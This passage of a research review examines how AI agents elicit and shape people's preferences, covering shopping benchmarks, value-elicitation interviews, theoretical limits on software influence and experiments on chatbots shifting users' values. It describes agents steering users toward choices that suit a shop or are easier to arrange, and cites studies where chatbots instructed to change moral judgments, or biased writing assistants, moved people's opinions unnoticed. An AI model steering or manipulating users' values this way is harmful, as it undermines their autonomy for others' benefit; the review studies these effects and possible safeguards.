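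Saracay and colleagues conclude that the agents taught shoppers too little. No agent volunteered explanations of technical features, and none got shoppers to form more than 54% of their preferences in any category. When agents showed items, they tended to describe the features the shopper had already mentioned. GPT-5.2 ended 37% of its conversations after two turns, and a fifth of its questions asked shoppers to confirm something they had already said. An agent like this might ask Ruth whether her budget is strict and never mention treads.

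The researchers tested this diagnosis by replacing the agents' descriptions of items with full lists of features. GPT-4.1 mini's average score rose from 36% to 46%, and gpt-oss-120b's from 19% to 30%. Both models scored lower when given the shopper's past ratings.

CoShop probably makes shopping harder than it is. It inferred from purchase records which features shoppers could discuss, so every clothes shopper needed to see examples before deciding whether a garment should be waterproof. Most people could answer that question straight away. All five models tested in CoShop are also older than today's best. But *AcCoRD* (2026), another benchmark, found a similar weakness. Some of its shoppers realise they want a feature, such as carbon-fibre plates in running shoes, only when the agent mentions it. On a scale where 1 means fully satisfied, five agents scored 0.71 to 0.80 on requirements that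 shoppers already had but hadn't mentioned, and 0.09 to 0.23 on those that arose during the conversation. Telling the agents to consider, before each step, what they didn't know did not consistently improve the results.

Training may work better than instructions. In *DiscoverLLM*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained small models with simulated users whose wishes become more specific as they see options. For example, someone who wants an essay with "a unique tone" may not be able to say which tone, but may recognise it after reading one draft that is too emotional and another that is too distant. A model earned a point for each wish it helped the user discover and was penalised for long replies. The models learned to offer several options when the user was vague and to refine one when the user was clear.

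In simulations, this generally helped users discover about 10% more than the best alternative. The evidence from real people is weaker. Of the people who wrote a story, poem or essay with the trained model, 84% rated the interaction at least 8 out of 10, compared with 80% for the same model without the training. With 75 participants in three groups, that difference is about one person. Some participants said the model anticipated their thoughts, while others found its options overwhelming or standardised.

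### Asking for reasons

An agent could also ask Ruth why she wants to get fit. If she says she wants to keep up with her sister, the agent could suggest a route with a cable car, an idea it could not have got from data about her workouts.

In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) developed an interview to find reasons of this kind. They define a value as something a person pays attention to when choosing and that matters to them beyond the choice. Someone picking a restaurant for dinner with an old friend may check that it is open and that it is quiet enough for an intimate talk, but only the second check reflects a value.

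In one study, a GPT-4 chatbot interviewed 500 Americans about how ChatGPT should answer one of three difficult questions, such as a Christian girl's question about whether to have an abortion. If a participant replied with a slogan, the chatbot asked what good thing the slogan was meant to protect, or about a time when they had acted on it. It then wrote a "values card" listing what the participant paid attention to, and the participant could edit the card. Someone who began with "pro-choice" might end up with a card about helping a person decide without imposing an agenda.

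Participants then read stories, also written by GPT-4, about someone who moves from one value to another, and judged whether that person had become wiser. The researchers combined these judgments into a map of which values people considered wiser in which situations.

The process took about 15 minutes, and 97% of participants arrived at a card. Afterwards, 89% felt well represented, and 89% thought their value's place on the map was fair, even if others had ranked it below another value. These are good results for a divisive subject. But feeling well represented by a card doesn't show that the card would predict a person's choices, and the researchers hadn't yet trained a model on the map.

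The stories are the weakest part of the study. Klingefjord and colleagues instructed GPT-4 to make each change look like a plausible gain in wisdom, so some of the agreement may be due to good storytelling. They acknowledge that they don't know how far a convincing story can sway people. They could test this by giving half the participants a story in which the character moves in the opposite direction.

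*Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) builds on this work by arguing that software should keep a value together with its justification and social meaning. Otherwise, "meaningful connection" turns into a count of daily users and then into advertising revenue. *Constructive Alignment* objects that the proposal describes what good representations would look like but not how to train or control a system with them.

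### What people endorse later

*Constructive Alignment* starts from the idea that people have several layers of preference. Ruth, for example, has immediate wants (staying in bed), practical goals (getting fit), commitments (being someone who keeps her promises to her sister) and broad values (family). Using software can change all of these, so the paper proposes limits on how software may change them.

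One limit concerns conflict between the layers:

Σₜ γᵗ · D(θₜ, sₜ) ≤ ε

θₜ stands for Ruth's preferences at time t, and sₜ for her situation, including what she believes about it. D measures how strongly her layers disagree about what to do, γ (at most 1) can give distant conflicts less weight, and ε is the most conflict the software may cause in total. An app that sends Ruth to bed angry with herself every night would use up this allowance quickly, even if she opened it willingly each time.

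Another limit is that when Ruth looks back at the end of the period, her dissatisfaction with everything that happened must stay below a set level. Because she judges with the preferences she has by then, an app could meet this limit by persuading her that hills are overrated. The paper also calls for people's changing values to be well grounded in fact and protected from manipulation, which should rule this out. But the paper is a theoretical sketch. Nobody can observe θₜ directly, and nobody has established what ε should be.

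A stricter rule from earlier work would allow only actions that are at least as good as doing nothing according to every set of preferences the person might come to have. *Constructive Alignment* rejects this rule because it would often leave the software doing nothing. Some influence is unavoidable, since even an agent that never mentioned treads would affect which boots Ruth bought.

Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2026) describes a recommender that would ask people a few days later whether something they watched had been worthwhile. It would also track what they are drawn to, which videos led them to other things they valued, and when they wished they had taken a walk instead. Occasional interviews would help it interpret these signals. Combining them is meant to stop the software from exploiting the weaknesses of any one signal. For example, a video that someone couldn't stop watching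 but later regretted would score well on attraction and badly on the later rating.

Forethought thinks a basic version is possible with current models, but expects problems with data and money. People may not remember what was useful, and a company needs many delayed ratings before its predictions are good enough to attract the users who would supply them. Platforms that depend on advertising may also resist a filter that reduces viewing. Forethought warns that closely related tools, which it calls "fallen angels", could manipulate or constrain people.

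### Influencing the answer

An agent that helps Ruth work out what she wants has some influence over what she decides. It can choose whether to explain treads or ankle support, and if it works for a shop with too many deep-treaded boots, the shop benefits when it explains treads. An interviewer could likewise lead her to decide that the holiday is really about her sister, then book a flat route because it is easier to arrange.

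CoShop couldn't detect this kind of steering. Its simulated shoppers always form the preferences that fit their target item, so an explanation can only bring them closer to what they were going to want anyway. Kim and colleagues point out the same limit in their own simulation, and add that the assistant would have more influence over which wishes people form if they started with no direction at all.

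Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026), in *Deflecting the Value Compass*, show that a conversation can shift people's priorities even when the chatbot has instructions not to push people. In their experiment, 200 US adults read about other people's dilemmas, wrote advice and filled in a questionnaire about their own values. Before writing about the second dilemma, some discussed it for up to ten minutes with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, while the others read a fixed list of considerations written by AI. The chatbots had instructions to act as a thinking partner, without recommending a decision or promoting any values.

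People who talked to a chatbot gave more weight to personal interests relative to social ones than the readers did, by 0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations. Most of the change was in self-enhancement, which covers values such as achievement and power. The shift was similar for all three chatbots and had almost disappeared by the next dilemma, which people considered without AI. The experiment had no group that talked to a human, so conversation itself may be part of the cause. Even so, an agent that interviewed Ruth and saved her values straight afterwards could be recording a temporary shift caused by the interview.

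Deliberate influence can last longer. Rahman and colleagues cite an experiment in which five-minute chats with a chatbot instructed to change people's moral judgments had an effect for two weeks, while neutral chats had none. They also cite research in which people who wrote with a biased assistant moved towards its opinions. Most of them didn't notice, and warnings didn't reduce the effect.

These results count against the easiest safeguards. An on-screen warning may have no effect, and instructing a chatbot to stay neutral isn't enough to keep it from shifting users' values. Asking users whether they feel manipulated may not help much either, because participants' opinions of the chatbots didn't predict whose values had shifted.

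Waiting looks more promising against accidental influence. If an interview changes what Ruth says she wants, the agent could ask her again the next day before paying for anything. Forethought's delayed ratings would help in a similar way. But a delay of a few days would be too short if the persuasion lasts two weeks. Neither Forethought nor *Constructive Alignment* reports a trial of its safeguards.

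A company could at least measure this influence by randomly choosing whether the agent explains treads or ankle support first, then comparing what people buy and whether they are still happy with their boots after a month of walking. If the order changes what people buy, the company is partly choosing for them, and their later satisfaction would help show which order serves them better.
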